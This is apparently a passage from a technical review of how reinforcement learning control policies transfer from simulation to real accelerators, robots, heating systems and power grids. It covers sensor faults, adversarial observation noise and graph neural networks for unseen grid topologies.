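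Comparing the learned policy with Bayesian optimisation is more informative. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the machine while tuning it, so it needs no simulator, and its results were almost the same in simulation and on the accelerator. The learned policy reached a smaller error than Bayesian optimisation in 96% of the simulated trials, but in only 13 of the 22 real ones (59%). Most of the policy's advantage in simulation therefore did not appear in the hardware measurements, though some of it may have been too small for the screen to register.

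Several policies have gone from simulation to a particle accelerator with little or no visible loss. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, describes one that steers the electron beam at AWAKE, an experiment at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. After training only in simulation, it brought the real beam to within 2 mm (root mean square) of its intended path in one or two corrections. A policy trained on the real beamline did no better. This comparison directly measures the performance lost by training in simulation, which here was close to zero. The task probably helped, because a beam's position responds almost in proportion to small changes in the steering magnets, which makes it easy to simulate.

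The survey also covers a Chinese linear accelerator, CAFe II, where a simulator-trained policy corrected the beam's path in about a tenth of the time human experts need. At COSY, a storage ring in Jülich, another simulator-trained policy matched human operators while working much faster. These results show that the policies are useful, but not how much performance they lost on real hardware, because they compare each policy with people and not with its own performance in simulation.

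### Losses that the final figures leave out

Engineers can revise the simulator, the task or the policy between zero-shot tests, and published figures usually describe the last attempt. At ARES, many earlier policies did extremely well in simulation, but some of them did not work at all on the accelerator. The median of 24.46 µm is for the policy that eventually worked.

The definition of success can hide a loss in performance, as one study of a legged robot shows. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Silveira, Marshall and Givigi, 2025) describes a policy trained to walk Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to a given position and heading. The policy commands only the body's speed and turning rate, and the robot's own software moves the legs. The team built the simulator from motion-capture measurements of how the real robot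 responds to such commands. In simulation, the policy reached every goal to within 5 cm and 1°.

On the real robot, the policy sometimes overshot the goal and then oscillated around it. The simulator had been fitted to the robot's speeds but left out the time it needs to stop. The one-number controller with a delayed measurement failed in the same way. Silveira and colleagues kept the same policy but widened the tolerance to 30 cm and 17°, which ended the oscillations in that test. The robot then completed a 197-metre patrol through a university building in 201 seconds, although some oscillations returned.

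The direct transfer was successful when measured by completed tasks, but the policy needed six times the distance tolerance and seventeen times the angular tolerance. This loss of precision is acceptable for a patrol robot that can stop 30 cm from a waypoint, but not for a robot that has to plug itself into a charger.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a digital twin of an occupied house in Madrid. The policy set the heat pump's water temperature and opened or closed the valve for each room. It ran the real heating in late March and early April without fine-tuning, and kept temperatures mostly within the comfort limits. Some sunny rooms overheated while their valves were closed, because the twin did not reproduce solar heating accurately.

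The final policy was "without fine-tuning" in that it never trained on the real house, but the team had corrected its simulator with information from the house. Two readings that the policies had used in simulation turned out to be unavailable there, so the team had to retrain without them. Measured outdoor humidity and sunshine also differed substantially from the simulation's weather file, and adjusting the simulated values improved performance in the house. Indoor humidity still did not match because of steam from showers when the bathroom door was open, so the team extended the building model to include it.

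One hardware mismatch remained because the valves receive their commands over Wi-Fi, and the metal box around the relays can block the signal. The policy acts every 30 minutes, so one lost command can leave a valve in the wrong position for half an hour. The valves take one or two minutes to move, which hardly matters at that interval.

### Where paired figures are missing

The Madrid study reports energy savings over conventional controllers in simulation, but reports no such comparison for the house. Manjavacas and colleagues explain that underfloor heating responds too slowly for a quick switch between controllers, and that weather and the residents' behaviour change from week to week. The gap in energy use between simulation and the house is therefore unknown, even though the same policy ran in both.

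The gap between simulated and real performance is hard to measure, even in a longer experiment. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The heat pump used 20.9% less energy than with a constant temperature setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). The controller learned from the house's own records rather than in a simulator, so it has no sim-to-real gap. But if a simulator had predicted a 30% saving, the interval would have been too wide to show whether the house fell short of it.

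The learned controller also kept the house cooler, so some of its energy saving may have come from less heating. The occupants reported discomfort three times. Model predictive control saved 18.1% in the same house over another month and kept comfort acceptable.

Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totalling 43 days. In a Swiss research building, two simulator-trained policies achieved energy savings of 27% over 5 days and 26–32% over 30 days against measured baselines. Learned heating controllers can therefore transfer to real buildings and save energy, but the studies provide much less evidence about how much of the simulated saving carries over.

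Evidence is scarcer for power grids, where no public study appears to compare a learned topology controller's simulated score with its score on a live transmission grid. For road traffic, Beerwerth and colleagues note that most multi-agent studies never leave the simulator, because running and synchronising several physical vehicles is difficult. Losses measured on model cars or an electron beam cannot fill these gaps, because the size of the loss depends on the task, the simulator and the chosen measure.

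### Change after installation

Training on the real machine is the clearest way to observe the effect of later changes, because it rules out the simulator as a cause of failure. In *Towards automatic setup of 18 MeV electron beamline using machine learning* (2022), Velotti, Goddard and colleagues trained policies on the AWAKE beamline for a different task from the steering described above. The policies set two solenoids and three focusing magnets to make the beam small and bright. After about a thousand training interactions, the policies reached the target in fewer than ten steps.

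The policies worked well for a few hours, but they were hard to reuse after a few days and failed to converge when tested again weeks or months later. Velotti and colleagues give no failure rate. They attribute the failures to changes in the electron source, which staff adjust before each run and often every morning by changing the laser's power, alignment and timing. The policies received no readings of these settings, so the same magnet currents produced a different beam after an adjustment. The team did not have enough beam time to test this explanation by adding the source settings to the policies' inputs. Much of the apparent gradual drift may therefore be a series of deliberate adjustments, although temperature and the magnets' past use also affect the beamline.

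CERN's staff chose numerical optimisers for this task. An optimiser can need a few hundred steps where a freshly trained policy needs fewer than ten, but it starts from new measurements each time, so it does not rely on outdated information.

The ARES policy held up better. Kaiser and colleagues tested it on nine days spread over 82 days, and the beam's charge varied by more than a factor of ten. They report no collapse like the one at AWAKE, although a gradual decline is possible because they give no day-by-day results. One likely reason is that the ARES simulator varied the incoming beam in every training episode, whereas each AWAKE policy learned from the beam as it was on the day of training. The ARES team also realigned the beam at the start of each day, which removed some of the variation. In a separate simulation, the policy kept the outgoing beam close to its target while the incoming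 beam changed steadily over 80 steps. The two machines differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that a policy's age matters less than whether its training included the kind of change that has since occurred.

Buildings change more slowly, with the seasons and with wear, and there is less evidence on how this affects performance. Manjavacas and colleagues simulated ageing in a generic house, with leakier walls, poorer windows and insulation that conducts more heat. The policies kept the rooms comfortable but used more energy. The increase may not reflect worse control, because even an ideal controller has to supply more heat to a leaky house. A fair test would compare the old policy with one trained for the worn building. In the real house, the policy has not yet run through the coldest months, when heating demand is highest.

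## What do noisy, biased or failed sensors do to a policy?

After installation, a meter can drift, a hard knock can displace a joint sensor, or a probe can stop reporting. In the factorisation used earlier, these are all shifts in p(o|s). None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested such a shift, but other researchers have measured the effect on drones, cars, buildings and a fusion experiment.

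### How a wrong reading passes round the loop

A wrong reading does harm only when the policy acts on it. The action moves the plant, and the next reading combines that movement with a new sensor error. The one-number controller, which should hold x at zero, shows how differently these errors can build up. This example uses actuator strength b = 1 and the cautious gain k = 0.5.

| Fault | Reading at step t | Long-run effect on x | Effect of averaging readings |
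|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, variance v | x(t) + n(t) | Fluctuates around 0 with variance v/3 | Less noise, more delay |
| Constant bias β | x(t) + β | Settles at −β | None |
| One-step delay | x(t−1) | Oscillates, then settles at 0 | More delay |
| Missing, replaced by zero | 0 | Stays where it was | None |
| Missing, frozen at x₀ | x₀ | Moves by −0.5x₀ at every step | None |
| Falsified by at most ε | x(t) + a(t) | Up to ε away from 0 | None if a(t) is constant |

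Independent random sensor errors partly cancel because they push the plant in different directions, but a constant bias β does not. With the update x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t) + β), the state x stops changing only at −β. This holds for every gain k at which the loop is stable, so a more cautious controller only takes longer to reach the same error. At x = −β the sensor reads exactly zero, so the controller's own data do not reveal the error.

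If n readings have independent noise of variance v and share a bias β, their mean has a noise variance of only v/n but is still wrong by β. Suppose a power line steadily carries 102% of its limit, and its meter reads 5% low with a random scatter of 3 percentage points. Averaging a day's 288 readings reduces the scatter to about 0.2 points, but the mean is still about 97%, so the operator becomes more certain of a wrong value.

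Averaging also adds delay, because an average includes old readings. If the controller uses k = 1 and acts on the mean of its last two readings, this delay cancels the entire benefit, and x has a steady variance of v, the same as without averaging.

When a reading goes missing, the software has to substitute some number. For the one-number controller, a zero means x is on target, so the controller does nothing and x stays where it is. A reading frozen at its last value can be worse. If the sensor freezes when x is 1, the controller subtracts 0.5 at every step, and x falls to 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 and so on without limit.

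An attacker who falsifies readings can choose the most harmful sequence of errors, which depends on the policy. If each error must lie between −ε and ε, the worst choice at k = 0.5 is to add ε every time, which acts as a constant bias and holds x at a distance ε from zero. Random errors spread evenly over the same range leave a typical (root-mean-square) distance of only ε/3. At k = 1.5, the worst sequence alternates in sign and drives x as far as 3ε from zero.

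### Noise and bias on a drone, a car and a building

Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) varied noise and bias separately in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*. Their policy steers a small drone past up to three obstacles to a target. They trained one version with exact position readings and two with noisy readings, with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 1 m, then ran 1,000 simulated episodes at each test setting.

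The policy trained on exact readings succeeded in about 60% of episodes without noise and in almost none once the noise reached 2 m. The policy trained with 0.1 m of noise succeeded in 72% without noise and still in 56% at 3 m. The drone can probably tolerate this much noise because its position is the sum of many velocity commands, so independent errors largely cancel. A bias of only 0.16 m made the policy trained on exact readings fail every time. The success rate of the policy trained with 0.1 m of noise held steady up to a bias of 0.11 m, then collapsed. Filtering the readings helped against noise but not against bias.

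The team then flew a real drone indoors, adding errors to accurate position data from motion-capture cameras. With a bias of 0.15 m, neither of the two policies reached the target in five attempts each. With random noise of 0.8 m added to the bias, both reached it every time. With 1.3 m of noise, only one of the ten flights succeeded.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that added noise can counteract a bias, but the noise may help only because of how they define success. A flight succeeds as soon as the drone comes within 10 cm of the target. A bias of 15 cm along both axes makes the drone aim at a point 21 cm from the target, and random jolts can then carry it within 10 cm by chance. This would not help a drone that has to stay on the target.

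For a road vehicle, the critical noise level may be close to that of real sensors. In *Energy-Aware Path Following*, Sabaa and Emam (2026) trained a policy to drive a simulated electric car along an S-shaped track. For part of the training, they used a noise level of 0.02, as a fraction of each reading's scale.

| Noise level | Equivalent error in sideways position | Tracking error (m) |
|---|---|---|
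| 0 | none | 0.314 |
| 0.01 | 5 cm | 0.308 |
| 0.02 | 10 cm | 0.369 |
| 0.05 | 25 cm | 1.549 |
| 0.10 | 50 cm | 2.015 |

Sabaa and Emam write that performance falls sharply only when noise exceeds 0.05, outside the range of typical sensors, but their figures show that error already rises fivefold at 0.05. They put the noise of good satellite positioning at about 0.036. They did not test that level, which lies between the highest level they found harmless and the lowest they found harmful. The sweep may be too harsh, however, because it applies one noise level to the whole observation, and real heading sensors are more accurate (0.006 to 0.017).

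Longer sensor faults can do much more harm to a building's temperature control. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) tested a DQN controller in simulated buildings with sensor faults of increasing length. In the worst of four zones, the rate of temperature violations rose from 1.42% without faults to 9.33% when each fault lasted one step and 43.19% when each lasted five. In a single-zone building, the rate reached only 4.17%. A fault-tolerant version with a learned temperature predictor cut that to 1.87%, but its energy cost was 9% higher than the ordinary controller's under the same faults. The ordinary controller probably saved some of that energy by leaving the rooms uncomfortable.

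### Errors chosen to do the most harm

Random tests can miss a dangerous weakness, because they rarely produce the one combination of errors that misleads a policy most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, therefore define a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. The plant is in the true state s, but an adversary replaces the policy's input with some ŝ from a permitted set B(s), for example all states within the sensors' error limits. The worst expected return of a fixed policy then satisfies

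V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

Only the policy receives the false state ŝ; the next state and the reward still depend on the true state s. In an ordinary partially observable problem, each observation has a fixed probability given the state, whereas here the adversary always picks the most harmful one. The model also differs from a *robust* Markov decision process, in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities and the policy observes the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up study, warns that researchers use "robust reinforcement learning" for both models.

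Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on simulated walking robots. Every rescaled reading could be wrong by up to 0.075, or 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Simulated robot | Return with true readings | Random errors | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random sensor errors reduced the Hopper's return by 8%, while errors of the same maximum size chosen by an attacker reduced it by 77%. The worst-case return may be even lower, because the 77% figure comes from the most damaging of five attacks.

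Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary can alter sensor readings, a policy may need to choose actions at random to perform best, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state at once. Suppose the adversary can swap the readings of two states that require opposite actions, as when a technician swaps two meter feeds. A policy that always takes the same action for the same reading is then wrong in both states, while one that acts at random is sometimes right.

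They also prove that the loss is at most α times the largest change that a permitted error can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Here α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore larger than any possible loss once the action probabilities change by more than about 0.5%. In practice, the bound is useful because it suggests a training penalty on the largest change in action within B(s). In the one-number controller, a reading error of ε changes the action by kε, so the penalty would favour a lower gain.

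With this penalty, the Humanoid's return under the strongest attack rose from 884 to between 4,690 and 6,074, depending on the method used to compute the penalty. Its return with true readings also rose. Training under attack alone did much worse. A Hopper policy attacked in half of its training steps earned only 174 even with true readings. However, the penalty protects only against readings within B(s), and a dead sensor's reading of zero may lie far outside any set built from normal sensor tolerances.

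### Training noise and state estimators

Adding noise to the readings during training is the simplest remedy, but the amount has to suit the sensors used in deployment. The drone policy that Joshi and colleagues trained with 1 m of noise almost never succeeded with exact readings, and it reached a success rate of about 50% only when the test noise was at least 0.3 m. Training noise also doesn't always help. In *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (2020), a simulation study of drag reduction, the policy trained without noise tolerated noise slightly better than those trained with it.

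A state estimator processes the sensor readings before they reach the policy. The Kalman filter, the standard example, predicts the new state from a model and the last command, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The correction is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the sensor is noisy. Because the filter uses the known command to bring old information up to date, it avoids much of the delay of plain averaging. In the drone flights with 0.1 m of noise, the policy trained on exact readings succeeded in two of five attempts without a filter and in all five with a Kalman filter. A simple low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations, did equally well.

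An estimator needs a model of the plant, and errors in that model enter the observation. It also passes on a constant sensor bias unless other measurements contradict it. In a power grid they often can, because the power flowing into a substation must match the power flowing out, so a biased meter's readings conflict with those of its neighbours. Adding an estimator after training also shifts the observations. The drone policy trained on 1 m of noise did poorly at every noise level when its readings were first passed through a Kalman filter, probably because the filtered readings were smoother than those it was trained on.

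### Training with hidden readings

When readings are missing, a policy needs another source of the same information, such as its own memory or neighbouring sensors. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), a study of cooperating learned agents, replaced one agent's audio input with zeros in half of all steps. The success rate of a system with a learned model of its surroundings fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a baseline that joined its inputs together succeeded 30.9% of the time. The paper credits memory, but the baseline also carried an internal state, so the way inputs are combined may matter as much. For power grids, *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) notes that graph neural networks can use the connections between grid elements to reconstruct missing measurements and smooth noisy ones. *MEMBOT* (2025), a robotics paper that puts a separate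 memory model in front of the policy, reports that most of the earlier work it reviews added artificial noise and did not model outages that persist over time.

Engineers can also hide readings at random during training, so that the policy learns not to depend on any single one. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, did this for DIII-D, a research fusion device in which magnetic coils hold a hot plasma in a chosen shape. In each training episode, each of 114 magnetic sensors had a fixed probability of being hidden, and a hidden sensor's reading was replaced by its running average. The team then tested the policies in simulation, hiding the 33 sensors that were out of service on the real machine.

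Sorokin and colleagues tested policies with 33 sensors missing. A policy trained with 30% of the sensors hidden had a mean shape error of 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for one trained with exactly those 33 missing. Hiding 10% during training gave 5.4 cm. Hiding 50% gave 3.9 cm, but on some shapes that policy lost control of the point where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. They conclude that the hidden share should match the expected failures. However, they also report an error of 4.0 cm for a policy trained with no sensors hidden. They appear to have trained only one policy per setting, so the differences may be due to chance, and the experiment does not establish that hiding sensors helped.

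On the real device, the plasma boundary's crossing point was 6.9 cm from its target in one experiment, against 1.0 and 2.8 cm in two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suspect a constant offset in the raw magnetic readings, which the usual reconstruction software corrects. In the first phase of a second experiment, the error was almost the same as in one of the simulators (2.8 cm against 2.5 cm), so an offset would have to affect some plasma shapes much more than others. If an offset was the cause, training with missing sensors had not prepared the policy for biased ones.

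The drawbacks of hiding inputs can be modest. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested this on six tasks, including driving, and reports slower learning at first but similar or slightly better final scores.

### Learning again after a sensor fails

Hiding some sensor readings from parts of a policy can also help it repair itself. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, trained groups of recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, to control simulated robots by imitating 50 recorded runs of a policy that the team had trained with reinforcement learning. Each network received its own random selection of the readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that do not use it still produce sensible actions.

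Each network outputs an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty, and the system combines these actions one after another. If the combined action so far is 0.2 with variance 0.04, and the next network outputs 0.8 with variance 0.36, the combined action moves 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 10% of the distance, to 0.26. After each step, without input from a human or expert policy, the system treats the final combined action as the correct answer and adjusts every network towards it, most strongly those with the highest variance.

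In their main test, Lemmel and colleagues added a constant 0.1 to one joint-angle reading of a simulated four-legged robot (about 6° if the angle is in radians). The robot could no longer walk, whatever share of the readings its networks received. When learning resumed, the groups whose networks each received about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered "close to the original performance" over 100 episodes, but the group whose networks received every reading did not. They ran three random seeds per group and plotted the recovery but gave no percentage.

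The robot therefore needed both hidden readings and continued learning to keep walking. Hidden readings alone were not enough, and continued learning failed when all networks received the same false angle, because their combined action then contained the same mistake. The method also assumes that a network outputs high variance when its input is wrong. Neural networks can output low variance on inputs far from their training data, so this assumption may fail elsewhere even though the system recovered here.

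When the team forced a different joint reading to zero, performance recovered only partially. When noise on two of a simulated running robot's readings grew steadily, continued learning let the robot travel further before it collapsed. "Real-time" in the title means that the policy updates at every step, not that it recovers immediately. A plant that cannot run badly for many episodes would need a backup controller during recovery.

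Lemmel and colleagues have not run tests on a physical robot or with several different sensor faults at once. Multiple faults would probably be much harder to handle, because if each network receives half of the readings, about half of the networks avoid one faulty sensor, a quarter avoid two, and only 3% avoid five.

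## Can a policy control a network whose topology it has never seen?

After a line outage, the same readings elsewhere in the network may call for a different response, whereas a failed sensor usually doesn't change what the other readings mean. Operators disconnect lines for maintenance and split substations on purpose, and storms bring down other lines. A controller in service for years will therefore encounter layouts that were not in its training.

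### Why a fixed list of inputs fails

An ordinary neural network takes its observation as a list of fixed length. Each position always holds the same quantity, such as the flow on line 7, and has its own weights. Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 50 MW each between two regions. Their flows are always equal during training, so the network may learn to estimate the total transfer as twice the flow on the first line. If the second line goes out, the first carries all 100 MW, and the estimate rises to 200 MW because the network gives no weight to the second line's reading, which is now zero.

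An outage doesn't change the length of the policy's input list, but a new substation adds entries for which the neural network has no weights, and it adds new actions too. The same thing happens when a machine joins a computer network. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) point out that such a policy fits only a network with the same size and layout as the one it trained on, so engineers have to rebuild and retrain it after any change.

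Designers could reserve spare positions in the policy's input and fill them with zeros until new objects join the network. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) expect this to work poorly because the same position may represent a different kind of object in each network, and one set of weights cannot easily suit them all.

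### Message passing on three nodes

A graph neural network attaches the data to nodes and uses the connections to decide which data to combine. In each round, every node adds up its neighbours' values and combines the sum with its own value. A simple version of this rule is

h′(u) = σ(W_self h(u) + W_neighbour Σ h(v) + b)

Here h(u) is the list of numbers that describes node u, the sum runs over u's neighbours v, and σ is the activation function. Training sets the matrices W_self and W_neighbour and the constant b. Hassouna and colleagues explain that the same matrices normally apply to every node.

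For example, suppose three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle and have readings 1, 2 and 4. Let W_self be 1, W_neighbour 0.5 and b zero, and let σ leave positive values unchanged. After one round, A's value is 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 4.

| Node | Reading | All three lines in service | Line A–C out | Line A–C out, D added at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
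| C | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | 3 | – | – | 5 |

When line A–C goes out of service, the sums at A and C each lose a term. When a fourth substation, D, connects to C, the sum at C gains a term and D applies the same rule as the others. Neither change alters the weights.

Information crosses one line per round. With A–C out, A's value of 2 depends only on A and B. In a second round, A receives B's new value of 4.5, which includes a contribution from C, and so reaches 2 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 4.25. After the last round, another shared function can turn each node's value into an output, such as the probability of switching that element, so the number of outputs also grows with the grid.

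### What shared weights leave open

Shared weights allow the network to run on a new grid, but its output there may still be wrong. In the triangle every node has two neighbours, so half the sum of their readings equals their mean. Training on the triangle therefore cannot show whether the task calls for "own reading plus half the neighbours' sum" or "own reading plus the neighbours' mean". Once A–C is out, A has only one neighbour, and it gets 2 under the sum rule and 3 under the mean rule. Ghosh and colleagues make this argument more generally about training data that fit several environments.

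Distance also limits graph networks. After three rounds of message passing, a node's value contains no information from a substation four lines away, even though switching a line shifts flows across the whole grid. More rounds extend the reach but tend to make neighbouring nodes' values alike, which is called oversmoothing. Hassouna and colleagues cite such long-range effects as one reason graph networks still need extensive testing across topologies, and they consider most of this work to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

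### Two unseen outages on a 14-bus grid

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) write in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* that earlier work on generalisation in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions concentrated on new patterns of generation and demand. They tested new layouts instead, on a simulated Grid2Op network with 14 substations and 20 lines.

Reinforcement learning policies for this task often end up never acting, because the grid's default layout is usually satisfactory. De Jong and colleagues therefore trained their networks to imitate the recorded decisions of two expert programs that simulate many candidate actions and pick the best. The *greedy* expert minimises the highest line loading at that moment. The *N-1* expert minimises the highest loading that would follow if any one line failed. Each network predicts the expert's decision from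 the state of the grid, and its accuracy is the share it predicts correctly.

De Jong and colleagues trained their models on data from the full grid and six variants, each with one line out of service. They held back two more variants, one without line 1 and the other without line 3. They compared an ordinary neural network with two graph neural networks, one of which distinguishes several types of connection, and trained five copies of each. To find out what accuracy was attainable on the held-back variants, they also trained the graph network that distinguishes connection types on those two variants alone.

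| Network | Seen layouts | Seen, no substation split | Seen, some substation split | Unseen outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 94.5% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Graph, one connection type | 73.0% | 94.2% | 54.8% | 61.1% |
| Graph, typed connections | 78.5% | 95.3% | 64.1% | 65.1% |
| Graph, typed, trained on these outages | – | – | – | 80.7% |

The ordinary network lost more than half of its accuracy on the unseen outages, and the typed graph network lost about a sixth. The difference is probably due to how each network represents an outage. In the ordinary network's input, an entry that normally gives the busbar at one end of a line changes to −1 when the line is out. Lines 1 and 3 were never out during training, so the weights for their entries were never fitted to that value. A graph network uses the same weights for every line, so what it learned from the six outages in training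 can also apply to lines 1 and 3.

The drop between seen and unseen layouts reflects more than the shift, because the two test sets also differ in other ways. For example, the seen set includes decisions by both experts, while the unseen set includes only the greedy expert's. Comparing networks on the same unseen cases avoids this problem. On those cases, the typed graph network scores 15.6 percentage points below the version trained on those outages, even though that version learned from only about a fifth as many examples. Graph structure recovered much of the performance that the ordinary network lost, but training on the tested outages was still clearly better.

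### From wrong decisions to failed days

De Jong and colleagues also let the networks operate the simulated grid for whole days while an opponent program disconnected a random line for four hours, twice a day. A day counts as completed if the grid can carry enough power to its consumers throughout. With the unseen outages, the networks completed the following shares of days.

| Network | Acting directly | With a simulation check | With a check and expert takeover |
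|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.7% | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| Graph, one connection type | 86.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Graph, typed connections | 88.0% | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| Graph, typed, trained on these outages | 92.7% | 95.0% | 97.8% |

The ordinary network and the one trained on the outages differ by 46 points in accuracy, but by only 9 points in completed days when they act directly. De Jong and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, several actions can relieve the same overload, so a decision that differs from the expert's may still be a good one. Second, a few difficult days produce many of the unusual states, so a network can get many decisions wrong and still lose only a few days.

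The design of the test narrows the difference further. A controller that never acts completes 54.2% of the days, and the learned controllers also do nothing until a line exceeds 97% of its limit. Each outage lasts four hours, so the grid has its familiar full layout for about 16 hours of the day. The accuracy test, by contrast, consists entirely of situations with an unseen outage. An operator would also care more about the failed days than the completed ones. The failure rate falls from 16.3% for the ordinary network to 12.0% for the typed graph network and 7.3% for the one trained on the outages, so training on the outages removed about two-fifths of the failures that remained with the typed graph network.

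The simulation check is a simple safety filter that simulates the proposed action and does nothing instead if the action would push a line over its limit. The check added between 2 and 4 points, and it brought the ordinary network to the level that the typed graph network reached without a check. In the last column, the greedy expert also takes over whenever a line is already overloaded, and the gap between the two networks shrinks to 1.5 points. The check helps on an unseen layout because the power-flow equations apply to any layout. However, it needs data on which lines are in service, and in these tests it used Grid2Op's own model of the grid, so the simulated physics matched the grid's exactly.

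Checking adds little time. On a laptop processor, the typed graph network took 4 milliseconds per decision without the check and 16 with it, compared with 0.7 seconds for the greedy expert and 4.7 seconds for the N-1 expert. With five minutes between decisions, even the N-1 expert is fast enough for 14 substations. The time saved matters on national grids, which have vastly more possible layouts.

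### Connections that the usual graph leaves out

The graph network with only one connection type did worse than the ordinary network on seen layouts. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to how most researchers represent a grid as a graph. In this graph, each generator, load and line end is a node, and edges connect elements on the same busbar as well as the two ends of each line.

Suppose a load is on busbar 1 of a substation and a generator is on busbar 2. An action could connect them, but the graph has no edge between them, so the load's node receives no direct message from the generator's node. The neural network cannot distinguish this generator from one in another substation. De Jong and colleagues call this *busbar information asymmetry*, meaning that the graph shows what an element is connected to now but not what an action could connect it to.

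Their remedy adds the missing connections and gives each type its own weights:

h′(u) = σ(W_self h(u) + W_same Σ h(v) + W_other Σ h(w) + W_line h(l) + b)

The first sum covers the elements v on the same busbar, and the second covers the elements w on the other busbar of the same substation. The term with W_line applies only to line ends, where l is the opposite end of the line. Adding the new connections without labelling them would work less well, because the network could no longer distinguish elements that currently share a busbar from those that do not.

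If the explanation is right, the typed version should help only where a substation is split, since otherwise all elements are on one busbar and nothing is hidden. The accuracies fit this prediction, with the two graph networks about 1 point apart when no substation is split and 9 points apart when one is.

The benefit of typed connections may depend on the rest of the network. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) used reinforcement learning to compare ten graph designs on a similar 14-bus grid, with five training runs for each. The policy with typed connections survived 93.3% of the test episodes, compared with 96.2% for the usual graph and 92.9% for an ordinary neural network. A compact graph with one node per busbar in use did best, at 96.7%. The most detailed graph, with a separate node for every piece of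 equipment, did worst, at 86.7%.

These results do not directly contradict de Jong and colleagues. Degenkolb and colleagues' policies use graph layers only to summarise the grid, and an ordinary network then chooses the action from that summary. De Jong and colleagues had already suspected that such extra layers reduce the busbar problem. The tests also used new days on the training grid, so they cannot show which graph works best on a new layout.

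An alternative to typed connections is to make each line a node and describe it by the contents of both busbars at each end, so that no potential connection is hidden. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) combines this representation with a separate agent for every line and a manager that chooses which agent acts. On ten validation episodes of up to 8,064 steps, the grid survived an average of 998 steps with no action, 1,206 with a version of the controller that lacked the graph network, and 5,667 with a version that kept the graph network but lacked the shaped reward. The graph network probably matters so much here because each agent would otherwise see only its own line. Fabrizio and colleagues, too, trained and tested on one grid.

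### Batteries on a rewired grid

Graph networks have produced less favourable results in reinforcement learning on changed layouts. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained policies to charge and discharge batteries in two simulated distribution grids, the local networks that deliver power to customers. One grid has 34 buses and five batteries, and the other has 69 buses and nine batteries. The policies earn reward for discharging when electricity is expensive and lose reward when the voltage at a battery leaves its permitted range.

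In this study, "accuracy" is the money a policy saves as a percentage of what an optimiser saves when it knows all future prices and demand. On the 34-bus grid, the optimiser saved $260 on average and the ordinary network saved $198, an accuracy of about 76%. Three kinds of graph network reached 70% to 75% on the same grid. On the 69-bus grid, the ordinary network reached 55% and the graph networks 53% to 59%.

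Gao and colleagues then rewired each grid in six ways without adding or removing a bus. They moved one or two connections within a branch, or attached a whole branch elsewhere. The ordinary network could still run because its input list had not changed. Most policies of both kinds stayed close to their original accuracy. A graph network that gathers data from several lines away in one round had the largest reported drops. On the 34-bus grid, its accuracy fell from 73% to 56% and 54% in the two cases where two connections had moved. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving two connections alters a node's wider neighbourhood more than its immediate one.

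On the 69-bus grid, the two better graph networks saved 9% and 2% more than the ordinary network, averaged over the original and rewired layouts. On the original layout alone, they saved 10% and 3% more. Their lead existed before the rewiring and did not grow with it, so it is not evidence of better transfer.

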